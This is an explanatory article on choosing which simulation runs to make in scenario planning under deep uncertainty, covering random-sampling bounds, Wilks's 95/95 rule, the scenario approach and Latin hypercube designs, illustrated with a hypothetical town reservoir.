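# Scenario planning with sparse simulation ensembles: choosing which scenarios to run when the parameter space is too large to cover

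## Why a scenario space outgrows any computer

Scenario planning tests a decision against several possible futures instead of a single forecast. Water utilities, grid operators and climate ministries often do this with a computer simulation. They describe each possible future as a list of numbers, run the simulation with those numbers, and note how their proposed decision turns out. As the list grows longer, the possible combinations multiply so fast that no computer can run them all. Planners can run only a tiny selection, called a sparse ensemble, so their conclusions depend on which combinations they picked.

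### A town and its reservoir

A hypothetical town draws all its water from one reservoir, and its council is considering a rule that starts rationing whenever the reservoir drops below 40% of capacity. An option under test, such as this rule, is called a plan here (many authors write "policy" or "alternative"). The town's engineers have a simulation that follows the reservoir day by day for fifty years, adding rainfall and river flow, subtracting evaporation and the town's use, and applying the rule. Thirty of its inputs are uncertain, including average rainfall, the length of dry spells, population growth, water use per head, leakage from old pipes, the amount upstream farms take, and how fast silt fills the basin.

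Each uncertain input is a parameter, and the parameter space is the set of all combinations of values the thirty parameters could take. A scenario assigns one value to every parameter. A run is one execution of the simulation under one scenario, and the set of runs in a study is an ensemble. Each run takes the town's computer three hours, and the engineers have the machine for 25 days, so they have time for 200 runs.

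If the engineers knew how probable every scenario was, they could use formal decision analysis, which weights each result by its probability and recommends the plan with the best average. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the American research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) explain that this method breaks down under deep uncertainty, when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of different outcomes. The town faces deep uncertainty because climate models disagree about its future summers and nobody has a defensible probability for what the farms will take in forty years' time. Lempert and colleagues also distrust the probabilities for a political reason, since parties with something at stake will tend to choose ones that favour what they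 already want.

Without agreed probabilities, the council looks for a plan that does tolerably well in most scenarios. Robustness is how well a plan does across an ensemble, summarised in one number by a chosen measure. One simple measure is the share of scenarios in which the plan meets a standard, say full supply on 95% of days. Lempert and colleagues use regret, which they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of plan *j* in scenario *f* is

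regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j′* of performance(*j′*, *f*) − performance(*j*, *f*),

the gap between what the plan achieved and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same scenario. If the rationing rule gives full supply on 93% of days in some dry scenario, and a new pipeline would have given 97%, the rule's regret there is four percentage points. A robust plan, by this measure, has small regret over a wide range of scenarios.

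The two measures can favor different plans. Suppose the engineers can run 100 scenarios for each plan. The rule meets the standard in 90 of them and the pipeline in 85, but the rule's worst regret is 20 points and the pipeline's is 5. A council that wants to meet the standard in as many scenarios as possible will adopt the rule, while one that wants to limit its worst regret will build the pipeline.

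### Counting the combinations

If the engineers allow each parameter only two values, low and high, each added parameter doubles the number of scenarios, and thirty parameters give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Running them all would take one computer about 2,040 years, even with a simplified simulation that finished in one minute. A thousand computers would cut that to about two years, but two values per parameter leave out everything between the ends of each range. Adding a middle value raises the count to 3³⁰, about 206 trillion, which would take the thousand computers about 390,000 years.

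Better hardware helps little, because each doubling of computing power allows only one more parameter to be tested at two values. The town's 200 runs are enough for every low-high combination of seven parameters, and 15,000 runs would be enough for thirteen. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, called checking every combination "combinatorially impossible" for any model of more than modest size, and observed that modellers therefore make at most a spot check.

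Volume gives a second view of the same problem. Suppose the engineers decide to ignore extremes and keep every parameter within the middle 90% of its range. For one parameter this discards a tenth of the possibilities. For thirty the shares multiply, and 0.9³⁰ is 0.042, so the box that looks so generous contains only 4% of the space. Everywhere else, at least one parameter lies in the outer tenth of its range, and the average scenario has three that do. A study confined to middling values has therefore left out nearly everything. (Volume is not probability, though. The 4% would be the chance of a middling future only if every value in each range were equally likely and the parameters varied independently.)

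The same arithmetic means we can't count on any run lying close to the actual future. If each of the 200 runs represents an equal share of the space, a cube with the volume of one share spans 84% of every parameter's range. Two scenarios inside such a cube can differ enormously in rainfall, population and leakage at once. In a claim central to the RAND work, Lempert and colleagues argue that a sufficiently diverse ensemble will most likely contain a useful approximation of the actual future, so whatever holds for every member will also hold for the actual future. With thirty parameters that all matter, no ensemble small enough to run is diverse enough to support that inference.

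The thirty parameters may not all matter. If the town's shortages depend almost entirely on rainfall, dry spells and demand per head, the space to cover has only three dimensions, and 200 runs are nearly enough to try six values of each in every combination. Bankes pointed out that for a well-behaved model it is enough to test the extreme points. If every parameter pushed shortages steadily in one direction, a single run with all thirty at their worst would show how badly the plan could do. Neither simplification is guaranteed to hold. The engineers do not know beforehand which three parameters matter, and Lempert and colleagues warn that a factor that seems unimportant at the start can prove decisive later. Simulations also have thresholds. A very wet winter might force the dam's operators to release water for flood safety a few weeks before a drought, in which case more rain makes the shortage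 worse. Most methods for choosing runs rely on assumptions about how simple the simulation's behaviour is.

### Stories and ensembles

Planners were choosing small sets of futures long before anyone could run a simulation 200 times. Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked at RAND in the 1950s and later founded the Hudson Institute, brought the word "scenario" into planning. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", such as the steps by which a small war grows into a large one. A narrative scenario is a scenario of this kind, told as a story and usually one of a set of three to nine.

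The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), who led the work, describes an early trial at the company's French subsidiary. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might keep or relax an oil regime that favoured national companies. These two uncertainties, with two outcomes each, gave four scenarios, and working out all four in the detail of a normal company plan would have almost quadrupled the workload. This was a small example of the counting problem, with staff time as the limit instead of computer time. Shell's planners later built flexible simulation models partly to ease it.

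They also found that combining the obvious uncertainties gave managers little to act on, and turned to studying what each oil-producing country had reason to do. In September 1972 they presented six scenarios in two families, one of them built around a disruption of oil supply. Wack later judged that "six are far too many".

There is little evidence to support the reputation these exercises gained from the 1973 oil shock. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, describes considerable hyperbole in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to project an attractive future for oil when producer states and environmentalists were stressing its limits. Wack himself conceded that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

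The other tradition grew out of dissatisfaction with large computer models. Bankes argued in 1992 that analysts were treating models of war or the economy as if they could predict, when nobody could check the predictions by experiment. One run of such a model shows only what would happen if all the guesses inside it were right. Many runs under different guesses can still support an argument, for example by showing a planner that one option holds up under every assumption tried, or which assumption would make it fail. Bankes called this use exploratory modelling and brought it to a wider readership with *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in *Operations Research*.

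Ten years later Lempert and colleagues turned it into a planning method that used ensembles of "hundreds to millions" of scenarios, and tried it on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They conceded that no present or foreseeable means could list every plausible future. Their software instead kept an index of the possible scenarios and produced any one of them on request. They also broadened the word "scenario" to include the plan under test as well as the future in which the plan has to work, two things that most water researchers keep separate.

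Lempert and colleagues made two complaints about narrative scenarios. First, any choice of three or four is ultimately arbitrary, and it may also be biased, because people prefer plots that turn on one dramatic event to plots in which small changes accumulate, such as a reservoir silting up over forty years. Second, a set of stories provides no systematic way to compare plans.

Both traditions remain in use. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) surveyed water resources studies and found that they used about 3 to 9 scenarios when researchers wrote coherent descriptions of alternative futures, usually with help from the people affected. When researchers generated scenarios numerically, they used about 100 to 15,000. Even the largest of these ensembles would be sparse for the town, because 15,000 runs would cover only one in 72,000 of the reservoir's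 low-high combinations.

### Four jobs for the same 200 runs

Which 200 runs the town should choose depends on its purpose. Lempert and colleagues argue more generally that analysts should choose runs based on the argument they hope to support or refute. Planning studies mostly have four purposes: estimating an average, finding failures, ranking plans and supplying stories.

The town's treasurer may want an average, such as the mean number of shortage days a year across the whole space, to budget for water tankers. The runs should then not favour any part of the space. This is the easiest of the jobs, because an average can be accurate even when nearly all combinations are untried, just as a poll of a thousand voters can describe a country.

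The engineer in charge of the dam worries instead about whether the rationing rule ever fails badly, and where. Suppose it fails only when rainfall, upstream extraction and leakage are each in the worst tenth of their range. That region is one thousandth of the space. If the engineer scatters 200 runs at random, about four in five such studies will miss the region and find no failures. It makes more sense to scatter some of the runs and then concentrate the rest around the worst results. That ruins the ensemble for the treasurer, however, because if 60 of the 200 runs fail after a deliberate hunt for failures, nobody can conclude that the rule fails in 30% of futures. But an ensemble with many failures and nearby successes is good material for scenario discovery, which searches a finished ensemble for simple parameter ranges in which a plan fails.

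The council has to choose between four plans: the rule, the pipeline, a desalination plant, or leaving things alone. A fair comparison runs every plan through the same scenarios, so the 200 runs cover only 50 scenarios. Only scenarios in which some plans meet the standard and others miss it help separate the plans on that measure. The ranking of the plans may stop changing long before anyone knows each plan's robustness accurately, a possibility that McPhail and colleagues tested on a model of a polluted lake. The ranking can also depend on the range of conditions the scenarios span. McPhail and colleagues recount a 2012 airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios spanned a narrow range of future demand, and lost to it when the range was wide.

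Three or four distinct, memorable stories about the future will serve the mayor better at a public meeting than 200 rows of numbers, and the reasons for including a particular story may have little to do with the simulation. Wack thought every set needs a scenario without surprises, even though such a future rarely happens, because managers tend to reject all the scenarios if none matches their own outlook. That scenario would be no use to the engineer looking for failures. The need to make a set acceptable can also narrow it. Around 2000, the United Nations' climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios from six models, grouped into four storylines, and Lempert and colleagues note that this consensus document contained no deeply unpleasant future.

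Several kinds of evidence bear on how to choose runs, and they establish different things. Theorems hold for every simulation that meets their conditions, but they don't show whether the town's ranges for rainfall are sensible. In computer experiments with a known answer, researchers score each method by its error on a function or small model they have already explored thoroughly, and the scores may not carry over to simulations that behave differently. Demonstrations show that a method can be carried out on a problem of realistic size, often without a rival method or a correct answer to compare. Real planning exercises involve deadlines, clients and politics, but a town that builds the pipeline never learns how the rationing rule would have done. All of these largely take the simulation and its ranges as given. To check the simulation and its ranges against the world, researchers need a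 hindcast, in which they apply a method as of some past date and compare the result with what followed. Even then, each test has only one real outcome for comparison.

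## What randomly chosen runs guarantee

The simplest way to choose the town's 200 runs is at random. For each run, the computer draws a value for each of the thirty parameters, independently of the other runs and with all values in a parameter's range equally likely. This gives provable guarantees that hold for any simulation, however irregular, and do not depend on the number of parameters. The proofs require independent runs, so they do not carry over directly to Latin hypercube sampling, a common method that spreads runs evenly over each parameter's range.

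### The chance of missing a region

Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn scenario lands in some region of the parameter space, such as the region where the rationing rule fails. One run misses the region with probability 1 − *p*. Because the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all *n* runs miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The dam engineer's failure region fills a thousandth of the space, so 200 randomly chosen runs have an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of all missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 runs, or just over a year on the town's computer.

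The formula depends only on the region's share of the space. It gives the same result whether the region depends on three of the thirty parameters or all of them, and whether it is one block or a thousand scattered fragments. This is consistent with the earlier finding that none of the 200 runs need be near the actual future, because random runs measure a region's size without mapping its location.

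The same formula works in the other direction. Suppose the engineers make 200 runs of the rationing rule and see no failure. They can't conclude that *p* is zero, but they can ask which values of *p* would make so clean a result surprising. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149.

If the rule failed in more than 1.5% of the space, fewer than one study in twenty would come out clean. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1.5%. The confidence belongs to the procedure: people who always reason this way will make a false statement at most one time in twenty. A handy approximation for the bound is 3/*n*. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, put the same result as a number of runs. To show that a plan fails with probability at most η, with confidence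 1 − δ, an engineer needs

*N* ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

runs without a failure.

One failure among the 200 runs would raise the town's upper bound from 1.5% to 2.35%. If many runs fail, the engineers can estimate the share of failures as in an ordinary survey. With 30 failures, the estimate is 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs, and the same is true of the treasurer's average.

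Comparing several plans takes more scenarios for the same guarantee, because each plan has its own chance of passing by luck. The town can run only 50 scenarios for each of its four plans. If it tested a single plan and that plan passed all 50, the plan's failure probability would be below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. To get a bound that holds for every plan that passes, Alamo and colleagues add up the plans' chances of a lucky pass, which raises the town's bound to 8.4%. The number of scenarios needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. With 1,000 plans, about 113 scenarios would give the same 8.4% bound, although each plan would need its own run in each scenario.

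### The largest of 59 runs

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience making official decisions from small random samples. They must show that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below a temperature limit in a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor core starts to overheat. Each simulation of the accident takes a long time and has many uncertain inputs.

Engineers want to know the 95th percentile of the peak temperature, which only 5% of accidents drawn from the assumed distribution would exceed. If the temperature varies continuously, each random run has a 95% chance of falling below this value, whatever the shape of the distribution. The chance that 59 runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, so the chance that the hottest run is above it is 95.15%. With 58 runs that chance is 94.9%, just short of the 95% target. If the hottest of 59 runs is under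 the limit, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the 95th percentile is under it too.

This is the zero-failure bound with a percentile as the dividing line. The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the general result in 1941 in response to a question from Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, gives this account.

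Wilks's rule came into use in reactor safety analysis through a change in American law. A 1974 regulation required deliberately pessimistic calculations of loss-of-coolant accidents. *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* recounts that a 1988 amendment allowed realistic simulations if the operator showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits, but did not give a number. The following year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted 95% in its Guide 1.157, but it set no confidence level for estimates from a finite sample. The German company GRS then applied Wilks's rule at 95% confidence, and after others copied it, regulators began to ask for an explicit confidence level. The standard is now 95% probability with 95% confidence, or "95/95". Westinghouse, the American reactor maker, switched to Wilks's rule from surrogate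 models (fast statistical imitations of the simulation).

American nuclear rules limit peak temperature, local oxidation of the cladding and oxidation across the whole core. Meeting each limit separately at 95/95 does not show that all three are met together at that level. Mendizábal Sanz therefore divides each quantity by its limit and keeps the largest ratio. A run passes only if that ratio is below one, and Wilks's rule applies to this single number. The town could treat supply, river flow and cost in the same way.

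The regulation also requires engineers to look for the worst size and place for the break, instead of giving break sizes a probability and sampling them. Engineers usually set the other inputs to typical values, find the worst break, and then hold that break fixed while sampling everything else. The town could likewise set the farms' extraction to its worst value and sample the other 29 parameters. Its guarantee would then apply to a future in which the farms take the most, and nobody would need to estimate how likely that is. However, this search can miss the worst break, because the break that is worst under typical conditions may not be worst under unusual ones.

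Using so few runs gives a cautious answer, because the largest of 59 values lies, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile of the distribution rather than the 95th. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, checked the rule on a bell-shaped distribution whose true 95th percentile is 1.645, and the rule gave 2.313, which is 41% too high. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, also disputes that the rule is the ideal tool it appears to be. More runs reduce the excess. The second-largest of 93 values and the third-largest of 124 also satisfy 95/95, and lie on average at the 97.9th and 97.6th percentiles. A town that sized a desalination plant by the largest of 59 shortages would probably build a larger plant than the 95% standard requires.

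Repeated attempts can cause the opposite error, in which a plan that should fail passes. If the true 95th percentile is just over the limit, a set of 59 runs passes by luck almost 5% of the time. An engineer who drew ten fresh sets and reported only the best would pass about 39% of the time. Redesigning the plan after each failed test creates a similar problem. Alamo and colleagues address it by requiring fresh runs for each new version, and more of them each time. At the 95/95 level, their formula gives 70 runs without a failure for the first version, 98 for the second and 162 for the tenth. They also show that if every version fails occasionally, this test can reject them all, including any that fail rarely enough to be acceptable. They give a variant that permits a growing number of failures.

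### Tuning a plan to the sampled scenarios

The plans so far were fixed without using the sample. Often the engineers would rather use the sample to design the plan, for example by looking for the cheapest combination of pipeline capacity, desalination capacity and monthly pumping rates that meets the standard in every sampled scenario. Because such a plan was chosen to succeed in those scenarios, its success in them is weaker evidence that it will succeed in others than it would be for a plan fixed beforehand.

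The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, measures how much less. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that if an engineer optimises a plan against enough randomly drawn scenarios, the plan will fail only a small share of the scenarios left out. Three quantities matter. The number of decision variables, *d*, counts what the engineers are free to set. The accepted violation probability, *e*, is the largest tolerable chance that the finished plan fails in a new scenario from the same distribution. And *b* is one minus the confidence. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that *N* scenarios suffice when

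∑ᵢ₌₀^(*d*−1) C(*N*, *i*) *e*ⁱ (1 − *e*)^(*N*−*i*) ≤ *b*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *N*.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most *d* − 1 failures in *N* runs of a plan that fails with probability *e*. Tuning ten variables to a sample therefore lowers certainty as much as seeing nine failures from a plan fixed in advance. With one variable, the sum reduces to (1 − *e*)ᴺ, which gives Wilks's rule. For example, if the only variable is the capacity of a desalination plant, the smallest plant that would have closed the gap in each of 59 scenarios is the one that matches the largest gap.

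The proof uses the fact that only a few scenarios determine the plan. With two decision variables, the cheapest acceptable plan typically sits at a corner where the limits from two scenarios meet, and removing any other scenario doesn't change it. With *d* variables, at most *d* scenarios determine the plan, and the rest act almost like new tests of it. If the plan determined by a particular set of *d* scenarios has a violation probability above *e*, it passes the other *N* − *d* scenarios with probability at most (1 − *e*)^(*N*−*d*). There are C(*N*, *d*) ways to choose the *d* scenarios, so the chance that the chosen plan's violation probability is above *e* is at most C(*N*, *d*)(1 − *e*)^(*N*−*d*).

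The earlier bound is loose because it treats every possible set of *d* scenarios as if it produced the worst tolerable plan. Campi and Garatti showed that when exactly *d* scenarios always matter, the chance that a plan fixed by *d* scenarios has a violation probability of α or less is αᵈ, whatever the problem. From this they derived the binomial sum, which is exact for such problems and an upper bound for all other convex ones. In an example with three variables, 1,650 scenarios and *e* = 0.01, the earlier formula bounds the chance of a bad plan by 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The binomial sum gives about one in 100,000.

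Solving the sum for *N* takes a computer, so Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, offer a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

*N* ≥ (2/*e*)(*d* + ln(1/*b*)).

For ten decision variables, a 5% violation probability and 99.9% confidence (*b* = 0.001), this gives 40 × (10 + 6.91) = 676.3, or 677 scenarios. The exact condition requires only 447. Alamo and colleagues replaced the constant 2 with 1.58 and *d* with *d* − 1, which gives 504. Raising the confidence adds few scenarios because *b* appears inside a logarithm, but lowering the violation probability adds many. In Campi and Garatti's table, with ten variables and *b* at 0.00001, the requirement is 581 scenarios for a violation probability of 5% and 2,942 for 1%. The thirty uncertain parameters again don't affect the count, which grows with the number of decision variables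 the engineers can adjust.

These are numbers of scenarios, and each candidate plan needs its own run in every scenario. Testing one plan in 677 scenarios would take the town's computer 85 days, and an optimiser tests many plans.

The theorem also requires convexity. For each scenario, any blend of two acceptable plans must also be acceptable, and the cost must have no local minimum worse than the global one. Pipeline and plant capacities may satisfy this, but a rationing trigger may not. In some droughts, triggers of 30% and 50% might both keep the town supplied, while a 40% trigger fails because it ends rationing just before the worst month. Choices about whether to build something, such as a dam, always violate the condition, because a blend of building and not building is not a possible plan.

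Without convexity, there is no cap on how many scenarios can affect the solution. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, give an example with six scenarios in which removing any one changes the solution. They therefore wait until the plan is finished, count how many scenarios suffice to reproduce it, and read the bound from that count. With 1,000 scenarios and *b* at one in a million, a plan that six scenarios reproduce has a violation probability of at most 5.4%, and one that needs eleven has at most 7.7%. The engineers can't know the bound beforehand. Counting can also be slow, since the basic method removes scenarios one at a time and solves the problem again each time. In the convex case it is often enough to check the scenarios that the plan only just passes, but *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex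 optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in other problems a scenario the plan passes with room to spare may also help determine it.

Judging the plan after solving is now common for convex problems too. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this, including a version that lets the plan fail some scenarios at a penalty. A town might well want that version, because otherwise one extreme draw can determine the size of its pipeline.

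Starreveld, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *ROBIST*, consider the classic approach impractical for medium-sized and large problems, because the number of scenarios it needs grows in proportion to the number of decision variables and the resulting plans are often too cautious. Their algorithm designs plans on a small, changing set of scenarios and tests the final choice on data it has never used. The test records only whether the finished plan passes or fails, so its strength does not depend on the number of variables or parameters, and it does not require convexity. Their formula is accurate only for large test sets, but the zero-failure bound holds for test sets of any size. The table gives the number of scenarios needed to limit the violation probability to 5% with 99.9% confidence.

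| What the engineers do | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Test one finished plan on fresh scenarios and see no failure | 135 |
| Test a list of 1,000 plans and accept any that never fails | 270 |
| Optimise ten decision variables, convex case, exact condition | 447 |
| The same, using the simpler bound | 677 |

Reserving some runs for testing looks like the better use of the town's small budget. The engineers could use 141 runs to design a rule by any method, including guesswork, and the last 59 to test it at the 95/95 level. If the rule failed, they would have no runs left to try another.

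### The distribution and the model

All these probabilities refer to the distribution from which the engineers drew the scenarios. Campi and colleagues write in their 2009 tutorial that this distribution sometimes describes how likely situations are and sometimes only how much importance the designer attaches to them. The town's engineers made all values in each range equally likely because they had no better idea. Their 1.5% is therefore a share of the box formed by those ranges, and it is disputed whether such a share may be treated as a probability under deep uncertainty.

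The failure rate can change greatly under a different distribution. In the dam engineer's example, the rule fails when three parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If each parameter really had a 30% chance of being in its worst tenth, independently of the others, the rule would fail in 2.7% of futures. If the three worst tenths always occurred together, it would fail in 30%. The 200 runs without a failure would be the same in both cases.

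The bound can be adjusted for a wrong distribution, but the adjustment can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. If no scenario is more than *k* times as likely in reality as in the sampling, the true failure probability is at most *k* times the bound. With one parameter whose real probabilities are at most double the assumed ones, a bound of 1.5% becomes 3%. With thirty such parameters, all independent, *k* can reach 2³⁰, which makes the bound useless.

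The plan may change the distribution. A pipeline could attract new residents and raise demand, so scenarios drawn from today's expectations would understate the load on it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that change the distribution, and its guarantee applies to the distribution that results from one particular decision. The town would have to draw separate scenarios for a future with the pipeline.

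Random runs also support conclusions only about the simulation, which may differ from reality. Mendizábal Sanz writes the real outcome as the simulation's output plus an error term, and random runs sample only the output. If the reservoir simulation leaves out algal blooms, a million clean runs provide no evidence about them. Nuclear engineers deal with this error separately from choosing the runs, by comparing their simulations with experiments and adding deliberate pessimism where they know a calculation is crude.

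### Showing that something can happen and that it cannot

A single run in which the reservoir empties proves that the rationing rule can fail in the simulation. It doesn't matter whether the engineers found that run by a random draw, a hunch or a deliberate search for failures, because anyone can repeat it. Whether the real reservoir could empty in the same way depends on how accurate the model is and on whether that combination of values could occur.

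No finite number of runs can prove that failure is impossible. Suppose 200 runs show no failure, and imagine a second simulation identical to the first except in a tiny region around one untried scenario, where the reservoir empties. Both simulations give the same 200 results, so the engineers cannot tell from those results which one they have. More runs leave less room for such a region but never rule it out. Likewise, the zero-failure bound falls roughly as 3/*n* but never reaches zero.

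To rule failure out, the engineers must assume something about how the simulation behaves between runs. If each parameter always pushes shortages in one direction, one run with every parameter at its worst extreme is enough, as Bankes noted. A weaker assumption is that shortages change smoothly. Suppose the engineers know that moving the parameters across their full ranges changes shortages by at most 40 days a year, and that smaller moves change them by proportionally less. A run that ends ten days short of failure then rules out failure in every scenario within a quarter of the range in every parameter. Those scenarios form a cube half as wide as the space in each direction, so two such runs could cover a space with one parameter. Thirty parameters would take at least 2³⁰ runs, or 1.07 billion, as many as trying every low-high combination. The engineers would also have to derive the 40-day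 limit from the simulation's equations, because no set of runs could establish it.

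## Spreading a fixed number of runs evenly

Runs chosen at random tend to cluster. If the town's engineers draw five rainfall values at random, the chance that one lands in each fifth of the range is under 4%. Usually some fifths get two or three values and others get none. A space-filling design positions the runs so that no large part of the parameter space stays empty. The engineers fix the number of runs first and choose every position before they see a result. Theorems show how much this reduces the error when the aim is to estimate an average. For other purposes, most of the evidence comes from computer experiments that compare designs.

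### A Latin hypercube sample for five runs

The best-known space-filling design is the Latin hypercube sample. McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979) used a computer code to compare it with random sampling and stratified sampling, which divides the space into blocks and samples every block.

Suppose the engineers can run the model five times and vary only two parameters, average rainfall (400 to 900 mm a year) and water use per person (100 to 200 litres a day). They cut each range into five equal bands and draw one random value from each band, which gives a list of five values for each parameter. They then shuffle the water-use list and pair the two lists in order, so the first rainfall value goes with the first water-use value, and so on.

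| Run | Rainfall (mm) | Water use (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 437 | 152 |
| 2 | 581 | 185 |
| 3 | 622 | 109 |
| 4 | 764 | 171 |
| 5 | 848 | 126 |

Each band of each parameter contains exactly one run. With 200 runs and thirty parameters, the same method divides every range into 200 bands, so every parameter takes 200 different values. Adding another parameter requires no extra runs.

The random shuffle can, however, leave the list in its original order. The driest run then has the lowest water use, the wettest has the highest, and all five lie on a diagonal line across the space. They still form a valid Latin hypercube sample, but no run combines low rainfall with high water use, the combination most likely to empty the reservoir. The engineers also couldn't separate the effects of rainfall and water use, because the two rise together. Rising and falling diagonals each have a one in 120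 chance of occurring. The five-run example in Lin and Tang's *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) comes close to a diagonal for two of its three parameters.

With 200 runs, an exact diagonal practically never occurs. But thirty parameters form 435 pairs, and the strongest accidental correlation among them is typically about 0.2. Designers can remove such correlations by reordering the lists, or start from an orthogonal Latin hypercube, in which no two parameters are correlated. Lin and Tang list one with 192 runs for up to 48 parameters.

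### Which part of the error disappears

The treasurer's average shows what the method gains. An average from *n* random runs has a mean squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the simulation's result across the parameter space. Stein (1987) derived the corresponding error for a Latin hypercube sample in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*.

The proof splits the result into pieces. Hold rainfall at one value, average the shortage over all the other parameters, and repeat for every rainfall value. The resulting curve, measured from the overall average, is rainfall's separate effect. Each parameter has one, with its own variance σⱼ². Whatever remains after adding up the separate effects is interaction, meaning that the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. For a large number of runs, the mean squared error is approximately

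(σ² − ∑ⱼ σⱼ²) / *n*.

The average of each parameter's separate effect is almost exactly right because its values are spread almost perfectly evenly. Interactions, however, depend on which values are combined in the same run, and the shuffle sets those combinations at random.

Two functions of parameters scaled from −1 to 1 illustrate the extremes. If the result is the sum of the two parameters, their separate effects account for all of it, and the Latin hypercube removes nearly all the error. If the result is their product, its average over one parameter is zero for any fixed value of the other, so neither has a separate effect and the Latin hypercube does no better than random runs. Five runs along the rising diagonal, at the centres of their bands, would put the average of the product at 0.32 when the true value is 0.

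If the separate effects of the inputs account for 90% of the variance in the town's shortages, 200 Latin hypercube runs give the treasurer an average as accurate as 2,000 random ones. At worst, Latin hypercube sampling is only slightly less accurate than random sampling. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, cite a proof that its error never exceeds that of random sampling with one run fewer.

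Boschini and Gerosa tested the Latin hypercube on two artificial functions of eight parameters. It cut the error greatly when the parameters' effects added up, but did no better than random sampling when the result depended on differences between pairs of parameters. They then estimated what fraction of merging black holes gravitational-wave detectors would pick up. In this fifteen-parameter calculation, the separate effects of individual parameters made up only 1.7% of the variance, interactions between pairs 12.4%, and interactions of three or more the remaining 85.9%. With 994,009 simulated signals, the variance of the Latin hypercube estimate was 0.96 times that of random sampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 200 repetitions. They still recommend space-filling designs for such work, since constructing one takes almost no computation compared with the simulations.

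Their stronger design starts from an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of settings of any two parameters appears equally often. This removes the pair effects as well, as it did in the second artificial test. On the black-hole problem the ratio was 0.89, again within the range of chance. The number of runs must be the square of a prime, and the prime must be at least the number of parameters minus one. For thirty parameters that means 29², or 841 runs, which would take the town's computer 105 days.

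The dam engineer gains much less from a Latin hypercube than the treasurer does. If the rationing rule fails whenever rainfall is in its driest 1%, a Latin hypercube of 200 runs is certain to find the failure because two of its bands lie in that range, while 200 random runs miss it 13% of the time. But when failure takes three parameters in their worst tenths at once, as in the earlier example, the parameters' separate effects account for only 2.7% of the variance in the pass-or-fail result, and the Latin hypercube is as likely to miss the region as 200 random runs are.

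### Distance and discrepancy

Designers can rule out diagonals by measuring how evenly a set of runs is spread, and several measures are in use. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two runs as large as possible. The closest pair in the five-run table is 2.24 bands apart, measured from centre to centre, compared with 1.41 on the diagonal. No five-run Latin hypercube does better than 2.24. A minimax design instead makes the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest run as small as possible.

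Lin and Tang explain that maximin designs tend to push runs to the edges of the space. Runs that are far apart in two dimensions may also share nearly the same value of one parameter. The usual compromise is to search only among Latin hypercubes for the one with the largest minimum distance between runs. For large designs, software finds a good answer by repeatedly trying swaps, without proving that it is the best.

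Discrepancy measures how unevenly runs are spread. With every parameter scaled to the range 0 to 1, the share of perfectly even runs inside any box would equal the box's volume. The star discrepancy, D\*, is the largest difference between the share and the volume over all boxes with one corner at the point where every parameter is 0. If the five runs in the table are at the centres of their bands, the largest difference occurs in the box with rainfall under 650 mm and water use under 150 litres. This box covers a quarter of the space but contains no runs, so D\* is 0.25. If the runs are on the diagonal instead, the box that reaches just past the middle of both ranges contains three of the five runs in a quarter of the volume, so D\* is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

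Discrepancy is useful because it limits the error of an average. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality states that

|true average − average over the runs| ≤ V × D\*,

where V measures how much the simulation's result rises and falls across the space. Unlike the guarantees for random runs, this is a certainty with no confidence level attached. The difficulty is V, which the engineers rarely know. For a pass-or-fail result whose boundary runs at a slant through the space, V is infinite and the inequality sets no limit at all.

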